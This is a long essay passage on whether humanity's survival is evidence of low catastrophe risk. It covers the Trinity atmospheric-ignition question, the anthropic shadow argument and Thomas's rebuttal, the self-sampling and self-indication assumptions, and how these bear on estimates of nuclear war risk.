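One early nuclear fear was of a disaster that nobody could have survived. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility at a 1942 meeting in Berkeley that an atomic bomb could set off a fusion chain reaction in the atmosphere. The heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that released enough energy to make the surrounding nitrogen fuse as well, the reaction would spread around the world.

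Hans Bethe, who went on to lead the bomb project's theoretical division, said in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute", according to Nautilus. But J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, was worried enough to travel to see the physicist Arthur Compton about it. Wiescher notes in lecture slides that physicists then had only estimates of how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another.

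The fire could spread only if fusion produced energy faster than the hot region of air lost it. Hot electrons give off radiation, and air is so transparent that most of this energy escapes. At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski. In a 1991 interview, printed in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe credited Konopinski with showing that the atmosphere could not catch fire. By the time of the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, physicists already considered it impossible, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the test would destroy all life on Earth.

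The fullest early calculation now public is in a secret report that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote in August 1946, a year after the test. They deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever the data were uncertain. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react about as readily as their size allows. Even so, they calculated that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature.

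The safety margin narrowed at extremely high temperatures, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to reach them. To heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius that far, a fission bomb would have had to burn more than a million kilograms of fuel. In a much larger region, another effect would drain energy from the electrons and stop the reaction.

The three physicists left open a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and they wanted more work done because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory, calculated that no explosion could start a self-spreading reaction in the Earth's air or oceans. They found that an ocean could ignite only if it contained about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as real oceans do and a bomb of twenty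 million megatons set it off.

The survival of the people at Trinity is also evidence, and very strong evidence that the bomb was not going to ignite the air. Ignition depended on physics, with hardly any room for luck, so its chance was close to either 0 or 100 percent. If the bomb had been going to ignite the air, nobody would have been alive the next day. Even the commenter who defended the many-worlds version allowed that surviving something shows that the chance of death was not 100 percent, and in this case ruling that out leaves a chance close to 0.

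But people could learn from survival only after the test, when it was too late to call it off. Surviving one explosion is also weak evidence about different ones. Early in 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman, who admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, worried that a planned underwater test might ignite the water. He couldn't take reassurance from Trinity, because that bomb had gone off above a desert. Trinity also couldn't show that a much larger bomb would be safe. Physicists could assess both cases in advance by comparing heating with cooling.

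The problem of missing observers does not affect laboratory measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, because the experimenters survive whatever the result. So even someone who thinks survival is no evidence at all can be confident, from calculations based on such measurements, that a nuclear bomb will not ignite the atmosphere. No comparable calculation can show whether governments will go to war, so estimates of that risk depend much more on the historical record.

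## Does the historical record understate the risk, as the anthropic shadow argument says?

The historical record may understate the risk even if survival is some evidence of safety. The deadliest disasters leave no survivors to record them, so our past may contain fewer disasters than planets like ours have on average. If so, anyone who assumes that disasters will continue at their past rate will underestimate the risk.

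The *anthropic shadow* is the set of past events that no present observer could discover because the observer would not exist if they had happened. People also use the term for the claim that these missing events bias risk estimates downward. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue for this bias in *Anthropic Shadow* and give a formula for its size.

### How the bias is supposed to work

The model covers one type of very destructive event, for example an eruption like that of the Toba supervolcano in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced the human population to about a thousand people. P is the chance that such an event happens in a given period, and Q is the chance that humanity survives if it does.

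Humanity can reach the end of the period in two ways. Either the event doesn't happen, which has probability 1 − P, or it happens and people survive, which has probability PQ. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the event happened, given that people are still here, is:

P(event | people exist) = PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

Unless everyone is sure to survive, this is smaller than P for any P between 0 and 1. Ćirković and colleagues divide P by it to get what they call the overconfidence parameter:

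overconfidence = (1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q

In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, a Toba-like eruption has an even chance of happening in any million years (P = 0.5), and humanity has a one in ten chance of surviving it (Q = 0.1). Out of 2,000 planets like the Earth, a thousand would have no eruption in that time. The other thousand would have one, and people would survive on only a hundred of those. Of the 1,100 planets still inhabited, a hundred, or one in eleven, would have had an eruption. The true chance of one half is 5.5 times as large, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the actual probability is 5.5 times "our initial estimate".

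The factor is larger for deadlier events. If P stays at 0.5, the factor is 1.5 when humanity has an even chance of surviving and 50.5 when it has a one-in-a-hundred chance. As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. The paper therefore advises having no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone.

One such event is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state, which would destroy everything it reached. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle colliders were very unlikely to trigger it, because cosmic rays with far more energy had been hitting the Earth and Moon for billions of years. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this history should provide "no comfort", because nobody could have observed a planet where such collisions had triggered vacuum decay.

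Parts of the idea were in print before 2010. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007), a paper about whether planets with complex life are rare, contains the same formula and the same factor of 5.5. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom argued that life's survival for nearly four billion years gives a false sense of security. Even if something sterilises a typical region of space every 10,000 years, they wrote, life on Earth might have survived through extreme luck.

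To avoid the problem, Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age as evidence. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe had time to reach them. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they calculated, with 99.9 percent confidence, that such catastrophes strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. They added that their limit does not cover man-made disasters such as "nuclear annihilation".

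Ćirković and colleagues also concentrate on natural hazards, though they name nuclear war as a threat to humanity's existence. They expect bias when scientists estimate a hazard's frequency largely from the traces it has left on Earth, as they do for asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. For man-made hazards, they say, it is generally difficult to learn much from the statistics of deep history. There is no geological record of how often governments with hydrogen bombs go to war. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh argues more generally that extinction would take events that have been very improbable so far or are unprecedented.

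*Nuclear war anthropics*, a post on a discussion site, extends the argument to the Cold War. It starts from a December 2021 podcast in which the host, Julia Galef, and the philosopher Toby Ord discussed the risk of a nuclear exchange. The poster thought that Galef's probabilities of war seemed reasonable individually but too high when added up, and that one would expect this if selection effects were distorting the record. Ord had written in his book *The Precipice* that such effects did not seem to have distorted the historical record much, though he noted that only a handful of papers had addressed the subject.

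### Jack, Jill and the barking dog

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the shadow makes no difference to estimates of risk. The argument uses a case called Supervolcano, in which the Earth has one inhabitant per generation. Before each generation there is a chance P of an eruption, and each eruption has a chance Q of leaving life intact. Jack is the *n*th Earthling, where *n* is large. He knows Q but not P. The geological record shows him the fraction of generations that had an eruption before them, and none of those eruptions was fatal. Thomas asks whether Jack should be confident that P is close to that fraction.

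Thomas says yes. His argument starts with an ordinary coin and changes the case a little at a time. Jacob wants to know how biased his coin is, so he tosses it many times. He gets heads on 40 percent of the tosses, a result that is most probable if the chance of heads is 40 percent. The more tosses he makes, the more confident he should be that the true chance is close to that figure.

Now suppose that Jacob's dog, Gemma, is watching. Each time she sees heads there is a known chance that she will bark, but she stays quiet throughout. Her silence gives Jacob no further information about the coin's bias, because he has already counted the heads. Gemma is more likely to stay quiet in a run with fewer heads, but if there were eight, and she has a chance *q* of staying quiet each time, then the chance of no barking is *q*⁸ whatever the bias of the coin.

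An eruption corresponds to heads, and a fatal eruption corresponds to a bark. Jill studies the Earth's history from Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She too finds a certain frequency of eruptions, none of them fatal. If life on Earth had ended, she would have been alive to discover it, so the anthropic shadow hides none of the Earth's history from her. Thomas concludes that she should trust the frequency just as Jacob does.

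Jack could not have discovered a fatal eruption, but he and Jill can share almost all their evidence. Both know how eruptions work, how often they have happened, that Jack and Jill exist, and which generation each belongs to. The only evidence they can't share is Jack's knowledge that "I am Jack" and Jill's that "I am Jill". Whatever the value of P, their shared evidence leaves each of them two possibilities, being Jack or being Jill. Thomas sees no reason why being Jack should be more probable at one value of P than at another, so if Jill should trust the record, Jack should too.

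Jack needed to look at the record even though his own existence guaranteed that there had been no fatal eruption, because he had to learn that he was the *n*th Earthling. Until then, for all he knew, he might have been Jill.

The step from Jacob to Jill is more open to dispute. Unlike a barking dog, a fatal eruption reduces the number of people who ever live, and that number matters in some theories about reasoning from one's own existence. Thomas thinks people should normally match their confidence to the known chances without first working out how a coin toss might affect the world's population, but expects this view to be controversial.

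A commenter on *Nuclear war anthropics* takes the opposite view of a very similar pair of people. Suppose your family has lived for three generations in Washington, a likely target in a nuclear war. The commenter thinks the long peace is less informative for you than for someone whose family lived in New Zealand, because a war would probably have killed your parents or grandparents. The New Zealander can tell you what they have seen, but the commenter thinks you should treat their report like one from a drug company that hides unfavourable results, because if there had been a war, you probably wouldn't have been there to hear about it.

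But you and the New Zealander agree about everything that has happened since 1945, so, like Jack and Jill, you should also agree about how dangerous that period was. A drug company can mislead people by running many trials and publishing only the good ones. The Cold War differs because it happened only once, and if there had been a nuclear war, nobody could have truthfully reported that there hadn't.

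### Why the factor of 5.5 doesn't work in reverse

Thomas does not dispute the arithmetic of the 2010 model. If P is 1/2 and Q is 1/10, survivors should expect to find eruptions in only about 1/11 of past periods. A commenter on another post, *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, explains this by imagining the world's history re-run thousands of times. The runs that still have observers will contain fewer catastrophes.

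It doesn't follow that someone who finds eruptions in 1/11 of past periods should infer that P is 1/2. Suppose Jack's record covers 22 periods with two eruptions, Q is 1/10, and he is trying to decide whether P is 1/2 or 1/11.

| What Jack learns | Chance if P = 1/2 | Chance if P = 1/11 | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 22 periods | 1 in 515,000 | 15% | 1/11, by about 79,000 to 1 |
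| There were two eruptions, given that life survived | 28% | 1.9% | 1/2, by about 15 to 1 |
| Both together | 1 in 1.8 million | 0.28% | 1/11, by about 5,150 to 1 |

If Jack takes his survival as given, the two eruptions are evidence for the higher rate, because survivors would usually find none at the lower rate (P = 1/11). But at the higher rate, life would almost certainly have ended long before Jack was born, so his survival is much stronger evidence for the lower rate than the two eruptions are for the higher one.

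He gets the same answer if he learns the facts in the opposite order. Two eruptions in 22 periods favour 1/11 over 1/2 by about 5,150 to 1, as two heads in 22 tosses would. Like Gemma's silence, the fact that neither eruption was fatal then changes nothing, because the chance of surviving two eruptions is 1 in 100 whichever value of P is right.

Thomas sums up the argument in three claims, using events that each have a 10 percent chance of permanently ending life on Earth:

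- (A) The long survival of life is evidence that such events are rare.
- (B) Given that long survival, the historical frequency is evidence that the true rate is rather higher than the observed one.
- (C) The two effects cancel out, so overall the record is evidence that the true rate is close to the observed one.

Thomas thinks believers in the shadow focus on (B) and forget (A), and accuses them of base-rate neglect, which means judging a claim by one piece of evidence and ignoring how probable it already was. The neighbour who had heard scratching in the walls would make this mistake by concluding from one empty mousetrap that the flat had no mice. Jack would make it by forgetting that, before he counted any eruptions, life's long survival had already given him reason to think they were very rare.

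An earlier post by Toby Crisford, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, had also argued against correcting for the shadow, though Crisford called himself extremely uncertain.

A more general model in the 2010 paper itself also supports Thomas. It covers N possible disasters. Each has a chance α of happening, and each that happens has a chance β of being lethal. The probability that observers exist and find *k* disasters in their past is:

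(number of ways to choose *k* from N) × α^*k* × (1 − α)^(N − *k*) × (1 − β)^*k*

Without the last term, this is the ordinary formula for getting *k* heads in N tosses of a coin. The last term is the chance that none of the *k* disasters was lethal, and it does not contain α. If every combination of α and β is equally probable beforehand, as the paper assumes, the best guess at α after seeing the record is (*k* + 1) ÷ (N + 2), just as it would be for a coin. The paper's example has two disasters out of a possible four, so the best guess is one half, which equals the observed frequency and includes no upward correction.

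Ćirković and colleagues expected that simulating many such worlds would show a strong bias among the survivors. It would, but the survivors' worlds would also tend to be safer than the average world at the start, which gives survivors a reason to think their own world is fairly safe, as claim (A) says.

### When the correction would be right

The correction does apply to people who go looking for survivors. In Thomas's example, David finds ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is little or no evidence that the diet is good for the heart, because David chose people who had lived to a hundred and would probably have found some even if the diet were unhealthy. But if he had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all ten had reached a hundred, that would be good evidence for the diet.

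Similarly, an astronomer who visited only inhabited planets and found that one in eleven had an eruption in the past million years would need to multiply that rate by 5.5, because the search left out every planet where people had died. Jack, however, has a complete record of one planet, which he didn't seek out for having survivors. Thomas says that neither version of David's study exactly matches Jack's situation, so the argument needs Jill.

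Thomas also reworks Tegmark and Bostrom's estimate that sterilising catastrophes are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average, with 95 percent confidence. Thomas points out that they took the existence of observers as given and counted only the Earth's late formation as evidence. They had rejected the simpler method of using the fact that no such catastrophe has reached our part of space in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. With that method, the same test gives a more reassuring average of at least 4.5 billion years. On this view, Hut and Rees were also entitled to count the survival of the Earth and Moon as evidence that colliders are safe.

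Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall raised a related worry in 2019, when they estimated the natural extinction risk for our species. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the yearly extinction risk is one in 100 million than if it is seven in 100,000. But perhaps a species needs a very long time before its members can study their own past, so anyone able to do so would find a long history behind them, whatever the risk. In the extreme case where humans gained this ability only just now, the 2019 paper's correction for this effect leaves the 200,000 years with no value as evidence.

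Thomas replies that humans first had to survive long enough to become able to ask the question, and that this survival is evidence of a low extinction rate. The correction takes that survival for granted, much as Sober's prisoner takes it for granted that he is alive. When Thomas includes it in the calculation, the chance of having become observers by now, given survival until now, is the same for every extinction rate. It therefore cancels out, leaving the original ratio of a million to one unchanged.

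### Defenders of the shadow

*A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin and two anonymous co-authors, 2022) defends the anthropic shadow argument and lists nuclear war among the catastrophes that people may have underestimated because of the shadow. In one example, an imaginary natural reactor in the Earth's core has an even chance of exploding and sterilising the planet in any 100 million years. The Earth has lasted 45 times that long, and the odds against its doing so are about 35 trillion to one. The paper calls this number the power of the shadow and argues that we can't use our survival to estimate how often such explosions happen.

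Thomas treats the same number as the reason not to believe in the reactor. The Earth's survival for 4.5 billion years is about 35 trillion times as probable if there is no such danger, so someone would need an extraordinarily strong independent reason to still think the reactor likely.

Turchin replies to three objections. The first relies on SIA, the rule that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. The second is that people could have made the same observation much earlier in history, and the third is that the Earth's climate regulates itself. Thomas's argument, made two years later, does not depend on any of them.

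Turchin also worries about what he calls *anthropic fragility*. If a catastrophe is long overdue and only luck has prevented it, a small human action might now set it off. His main example is runaway global warming. This is a fair warning about conditions that have never existed before, because past survival is weak evidence about them. But it gives no independent reason to think that a catastrophe is overdue. If long survival is evidence that such catastrophes are rare, it is also evidence that we are not close to one.

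Another defence, *"We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again" is a fallacy*, uses a simulation of 100,000 worlds. Disasters in these worlds range from killing 2 percent of the population to killing everyone, in steps of two percentage points, and each size has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. The simulation estimates how common disasters would look to an average observer who knew their world's complete history. The frequencies look nearly right, except for disasters that kill everyone. But when the worst disasters also slow population growth and reduce how many people a world can support, the average observer puts the most severe survivable disasters at about half their true frequency.

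Lucky worlds have more people, so an average over people gives those worlds more weight. But the simulation has the same limitation as the factor of 5.5. It fixes the true rate in advance and calculates what people will see, whereas people in a real world have to estimate the rate from what they see. The result doesn't show that they would be wrong to trust a long record, unless the number of observers is evidence about the rate.

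Theorists still disagree about how to reason from our own survival. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) recommend using all the available evidence while allowing that it "could have been otherwise". Thomas thinks this possibility doesn't matter in itself. Brewer and colleagues multiply the chance that someone with exactly your memories exists by the chance of picking that person at random from all observers. If there is only one Earth, the chance that such a person exists falls as the danger rises, so survival still counts as evidence of safety. But the random pick makes the answer depend on the total number of observers, which Thomas wants to keep out of ordinary reasoning about chances.

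### Nuclear crises

To apply the 2010 model to the nuclear age, let P be the chance that a crisis that could end in nuclear war occurs in a given year, and Q the chance that humanity survives such a crisis. If any nuclear war would kill everyone, surviving a crisis means avoiding war. By the shadow argument, the years since 1945 then contain fewer crises than we should expect in future.

Even people who accept that argument should make only a small correction, because the overconfidence factor can never exceed 1 ÷ Q, where Q is humanity's chance of getting through each crisis. In Dynomight's example, a crisis as bad as the one over Cuba has a 4 percent chance of happening each year and a 25 percent chance of ending in war, so Q is 0.75 and the factor is 1.32. The factor could reach 5.5 only if Q were below one in five.

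The small number of crises creates much more uncertainty. Thomas's conclusion is about long records. Even if historians agreed that there had been exactly three crises of this kind in 81 years, that record would hardly help us tell whether P is 2 percent a year or 6 percent. The chance of exactly three crises is about 14 percent at the lower rate and 15 percent at the higher one.

The same caution applies if one counts wars instead of crises. The observed frequency of nuclear war since August 1945 is zero, and by claim (C) the true rate should be close to that. But Thomas notes that an observed frequency of zero is probably an underestimate, because the true rate can't be any lower. A coin that lands tails a thousand times in a row probably still has some chance of landing heads. Also, 81 years is too short a period to distinguish a yearly risk of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent.

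Jack also knows how deadly eruptions are, whereas nobody knows how likely a nuclear crisis is to end in war. This uncertainty does not by itself restore the anthropic shadow, because the general 2010 model allows both the frequency and the deadliness of disasters to be unknown, and the best estimate of the frequency is still the same as for a coin. But it leaves the danger of each crisis very uncertain. The chance of getting through three crises without war is 73 percent if each had a 10 percent chance of ending in war, and 42 percent if each had a 25 percent chance. Someone who initially thought every probability of war equally likely would still put the chance that the next crisis ends in war at 20 percent after three peaceful outcomes.

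That model also assumes that how often crises happen is unrelated to how dangerous they are, which may be wrong for governments. Reckless leaders may both get into more crises and handle them worse. If so, getting through several crises suggests that leaders have been fairly careful, and that the true rate of crises is somewhat lower than the count indicates. But if leaders who face frequent crises get better at ending them, the same record suggests that the true rate is somewhat higher. Either way, Jill would have to make the same adjustment from Mars.

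Finally, both Thomas and the 2010 paper assume that P and Q stay the same over time. That may be reasonable for volcanoes over many generations, but the nuclear danger has changed since 1945. Jill could watch every crisis from a safe distance and still not know how relevant the crises of the 1960s are to the danger in 2027.

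## Does the answer depend on how we reason about our own place among observers?

Thomas's argument that the anthropic shadow makes no difference leaves out the number of people who ever live. Many theorists think that number matters when people reason from their own existence. They disagree about how, and the two best-known rules, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA), can give very different answers to the same question. If either rule implied that survival provides no evidence, the anthropic shadow would be real.

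### Ten rooms and a coin

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates one person, in room 1 of a building. If it lands tails, the machine creates ten people, one in each of rooms 1 to 10. The rooms look the same from inside. You wake up in one of them, knowing all this, and wonder how the coin landed.

The *self-sampling assumption* (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in your *reference class*, which here is everyone the machine creates. Somebody would have woken up either way, so under SSA the chance of heads is still 50 percent.

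The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) is the rule that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails would create ten times as many people as heads, so under SIA it is ten times as probable, and heads has a 9 percent chance.

Now you open the door and see that you are in room 1. You were certain to be there if the coin landed heads, but had a one in ten chance if it landed tails, so under either rule seeing room 1 favours heads by 10 to 1. The chance of heads rises from 50 to 91 percent under SSA, and from 9 to 50 percent under SIA.

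The choice of reference class can change the SSA answer. Suppose 90 caretakers work in the building however the coin lands, and you include them in the class. The person in room 1 is then one of 91 people after heads and one of 100 after tails, so the chance of heads is only 52 percent. Under SIA it is 50 percent with or without the caretakers.

Brewer and colleagues treat the random draw as a metaphor, so nobody has to believe that a lottery assigns people to bodies. It stands for your position before you know what your memories contain, when you know only that they must be one of the sets of memories the universe produces.

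Both rules have consequences that many people find hard to accept. SSA leads to the *doomsday argument*. Suppose that either a billion or a trillion humans will ever live, with equal probability, and you then learn that you are the 45-millionth. If you are a random draw from all humans, this birth rank is a thousand times as probable with the smaller total, so you should be almost sure that humanity will end early.

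Under SIA, the larger total starts with a thousand-to-one advantage, which exactly cancels the doomsday argument. But the same reasoning would let a philosopher settle a dispute between two theories of the universe without testing either, just by choosing the one with more people.

### One world, one cold war

In 2023 Jessica Taylor, a writer on AI and philosophy, applied both rules to a simple model of the Cold War. Taylor had expected SSA to support the anthropic shadow if there was only one inhabited world, but found that it did not.

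In the model, the world has either a high or a low underlying nuclear risk, and a cold war either happens or doesn't. The four combinations are equally likely. If a cold war happens, the chance of extinction is 99 percent in a high-risk world and 10 percent in a low-risk one. A billion people live before the time of the cold war. Another billion live after it, unless everyone has died.

Before you know when you live, the chance that the risk is high is 50 percent under the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), it is 43.6 percent, because SIA gives less weight to worlds with fewer people, and high-risk worlds are less likely to have a second billion people.

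Then you learn that a cold war happened and that you live after it. To compare the worlds, SSA multiplies each world's probability by the *share* of its people who are in your position. SIA multiplies it by the *number* of people in your position, counted here in billions.

| World | Probability | People who ever live | SSA weight | SIA weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, cold war, extinction | 24.75% | 1 billion | 0 | 0 |
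| High risk, cold war, survival | 0.25% | 2 billion | 0.00125 | 0.0025 |
| Low risk, cold war, extinction | 2.5% | 1 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Low risk, cold war, survival | 22.5% | 2 billion | 0.1125 | 0.225 |
| High risk, no cold war | 25% | 2 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Low risk, no cold war | 25% | 2 billion | 0 | 0 |

Only two worlds are still possible, and under both rules the low-risk one is 90 times as probable as the high-risk one. The chance that the risk was high has therefore fallen to 1.1 percent.

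The rules agree because the two remaining worlds have the same population, so using shares instead of numbers divides both weights by the same total and doesn't change their ratio. Different chances of extinction would change the odds, but equally under both rules. The rules would still agree if five billion people lived after the cold war instead of one billion.

The ratio of 90 to 1 is the 90 percent chance of survival in a low-risk world divided by the 1 percent chance in a high-risk one. Armstrong's calculation, which uses neither SSA nor SIA, would give the same answer.

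### A second planet

The two rules can disagree when the worlds that are still possible have different populations. In September 2024, people discussing Thomas's paper on an internet forum worked out how much difference this makes.

The economist Philip Trammell imagined a planet with one observer in each period. The chance that a supervolcano ends life after any period is either one in two or one in ten, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely. If the planet can last at most two periods, the observer in the second period should give the one-in-two hypothesis a probability of 5/14, or about 36 percent, under either rule.

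If the planet could last for a third period, the probability that the danger is high rises to about 40 percent under SSA but stays at 36 percent under SIA. It rises under SSA because high danger makes a third observer less likely, so the second observer tends to be a larger share of everyone who ever lives.

The researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed out that a second planet has a similar effect even if there are only two periods. Suppose you are alive in the second period on one of two planets, each with its own volcano. If the other planet also survived, four people ever live and you are one of them. If it didn't, you are one of three. Under SSA, the probability of being you is:

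- dangerous hypothesis: (1/4 × 1/4) + (1/4 × 1/3) = 0.146
- safer hypothesis: (0.81 × 1/4) + (0.09 × 1/3) = 0.233

The chance of the dangerous hypothesis is therefore 0.385 under SSA and still 0.357 under SIA. Finnveden noted that adding planets would widen the gap, but never by much. Even with unlimited planets, the SSA answer in this example rises only to about 0.41.

Trammell replied that the gap is a remnant of the doomsday argument. He changed the two hypotheses to a 50 percent risk and no risk, and compared what people should think before and after the danger.

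| Rule and number of planets | Chance of the dangerous hypothesis in period 1 | In period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SIA, one or two planets | 50% | 33% |
| SSA, one planet | 60% | 33% |
| SSA, two planets | 59% | 37% |

(Trammell gives 5/8 for the first figure in the bottom row, but the sum he writes out comes to about 59 percent.)

In period 1, the dangerous hypothesis is more probable under SSA than under SIA because of the doomsday argument, on which you are more likely to find yourself early if few people come later. With one planet, once you reach period 2, you know exactly how many people there will ever be, so the doomsday argument no longer applies and SSA and SIA agree. With two planets, you still don't know whether the other survived, so the argument still partly applies.

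If there were an anthropic shadow, survival would be weaker evidence of safety than other evidence is. In Trammell's example, survival lowers the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by a factor of 2 under SIA, just as a dry day would lower the odds that you live somewhere with a 50 percent chance of rain each day. Under SSA with two planets, it lowers them by a factor of about 2.4. Survival is therefore slightly stronger evidence under SSA, but the estimated probability of the dangerous hypothesis is still higher than under SIA because it started higher.

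Finnveden found this persuasive. He had already noted that Jill, watching from Mars, would also get different answers from SSA and SIA, so Jack's inability to observe a fatal eruption does not explain the difference.

What remains of the doomsday argument can be much larger if survivors have a long future. Suppose a hundred planets like the one in Taylor's model each go through a cold war. The population dies out on ninety-nine of them if the risk is high and on ten if it is low. Under SSA, with everyone who ever lives in the reference class, being alive after the cold war favours low risk by about 48 to 1. But if a further trillion people will eventually live on each surviving planet, the ratio is only about 1.1 to 1.

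Survival still changes the odds by a factor of 90 in that case. But the doomsday argument had already favoured high risk by about 82 to 1, because if the risk was low, many more people would be still to come and only a small share of all observers would live this early. Toby Crisford says that using a broad reference class amounts to adding the doomsday argument to the ordinary estimate, and he doesn't think the result deserves the name "anthropic shadow". Someone who rejects the doomsday argument has no reason to accept this result either.

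### What a full shadow would take

In a full anthropic shadow, survivors of a danger would learn nothing from their survival about how great the danger was. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) gives that result if your reference class contains only people alive after the danger, there are so many worlds that some people are certain to survive, and the danger kills everyone in any world it strikes. If wars left survivors, those survivors would be in the reference class too, and finding yourself in a peaceful world would be evidence that the danger was smaller.

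In the example with a hundred planets, this reference class would contain only the people on the surviving planets. They would all look back on a cold war that ended peacefully, whether one planet survived or ninety, so the chance of high risk would remain at 50 percent.

Narrowing the reference class does not produce a shadow if there is only one world. If everyone died, the class would be empty, and under SSA you consider only worlds where the class has at least one member. The odds in Taylor's original model would still be 90 to 1. To get a shadow with one world, you would have to take your own existence for granted, as Sober's prisoner does.

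Crisford argues that survival is evidence, using an example with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. If survival were not evidence about which gun you had picked, you would have no reason to prefer either gun for a second round. But people who keep the same gun have about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, while people who switch have about a one in 1,000 chance, because they are certain to use the dangerous gun once.

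Jonas Moss had argued in the comments that we should take our existence as given, but he later agreed that this was incoherent. It would mean treating survival as certain when learning about the gun but not when deciding whether to fire it again.

*Nuclear Fine-Tuning* instead assumes that there are many worlds. Its author, an undergraduate philosophy student, compares the absence of a global nuclear catastrophe with the apparent fine-tuning of physics for life. If many universes exist, some will allow life by chance, and observers will find themselves in one of those. The author argues that, similarly, if there are many Earths, some will avoid nuclear catastrophe by luck even if the risk is high, so our survival does not show that the risk was low. The author is about 90 percent confident of this.

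The existence of many worlds would not settle how risky our own history was, though it would make it unsurprising that *somebody* survived. The paper's calculation compares only people living in the 2020s across these worlds, which leaves out everyone who lived before the danger. A full shadow requires this narrow reference class, but the paper does not argue for it separately. With SIA, survival would still be evidence of low risk however many worlds there were.

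The blogger Scott Alexander raised a similar question in the forum discussion. Most planets can't support life, so we would be wrong to conclude from the Earth's conditions that such conditions are common. He asked why we wouldn't be just as wrong to conclude from our survival that disasters are rare. Trammell answered that the Earth's long record is weak evidence about how hospitable other planets are, but increasingly good evidence that our own is hospitable and has not just been lucky.

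### How strange is the reference class?

Crisford accepts that a full shadow is technically possible, but thinks it needs a very odd reference class. His example is the class of all observers who live exactly a million years into their planet's history. The equivalent for us is unclear. It might be everyone who lives 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began there, or 100,000 years after its inhabitants developed language.

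Crisford borrows a test from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who formalised SSA. Bostrom thinks a scientifically respectable conclusion should not depend much on the choice of reference class, and he rejects the doomsday argument because it works only with a very broad one. Crisford thinks the anthropic shadow fails the same test because it works only with a very narrow one. Finnveden found no mention of reference classes or SSA in the 2010 paper on the shadow, which Bostrom co-wrote.

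Taylor points out another oddity in limiting the reference class to people who have lived since nuclear weapons became possible. If humanity survived a second cold war, that class would include people who lived before the second danger as well as after it, so surviving it would be evidence of safety, even though surviving the first was not. To keep the anthropic shadow, you would have to choose a new class after every danger.

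Alexander was less troubled, and by 18 September 2024 he had concluded that the shadow could hold if there are many planets, which he thought likely, and if one is "willing to accept weird things about reference classes". He thought this was about as weird as the subject's other paradoxes.

Trammell disagreed. He thought nobody had defended the kind of rule the shadow requires, and that most people who worked through such a rule's implications would find them stranger than those of SSA or SIA. Finnveden called a reference class tied to a period of history "wild", though he admitted he had never understood how people were supposed to choose one.

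Alexander is right that any use of SSA requires a hard-to-justify choice. But the shadow appears only under one particular choice, and the main reason for making that choice seems to be that it produces the shadow.

Turchin does offer an independent reason for a narrow reference class. He argues that you should treat yourself as a random draw from people whose thinking is relevantly like yours. For questions about the anthropic shadow, those are people who can understand the idea, which excludes hunter-gatherers and medieval writers, however intelligent they were. By his count, such people have existed for about fifty years, since the physicist Brandon Carter proposed the anthropic principle in the 1970s.

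Most qualified observers have therefore lived after the Cuban missile crisis. Turchin adds that a nuclear war would hit the big university centres and prevent the internet from developing, so he thinks it could count as the extinction of qualified observers even if many other people survived.

But he still thinks the long peace provides some evidence. He considers three hypotheses, on which the median time from the invention of nuclear weapons to a nuclear war is 10, 100 or 1,000 years. If it were 10 years, we would be unlikely to find ourselves as late as 75 years after the invention. If it were 1,000 years, he thinks we would be surprisingly early. He concludes that 100 years fits best.

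We can estimate this roughly by assuming many worlds, each with the same number of observers every year until a war.

| Method | 100 years compared with 10 | 100 years compared with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calculation from 75 years of peace | 108 to 1 in favour | 1.6 to 1 against |
| Random draw from observers since the invention of nuclear weapons | 11 to 1 in favour | 6 to 1 in favour |
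| Random draw from observers over the last 50 years only | about 2 to 1 in favour | about 7 to 1 in favour |

Turchin's reference class therefore greatly weakens the evidence against a very high risk, but doesn't remove it. Much of the change comes from the doomsday argument, which is also the only reason 100 years does better than 1,000. The rest comes from ignoring the years before anyone thought about anthropics.

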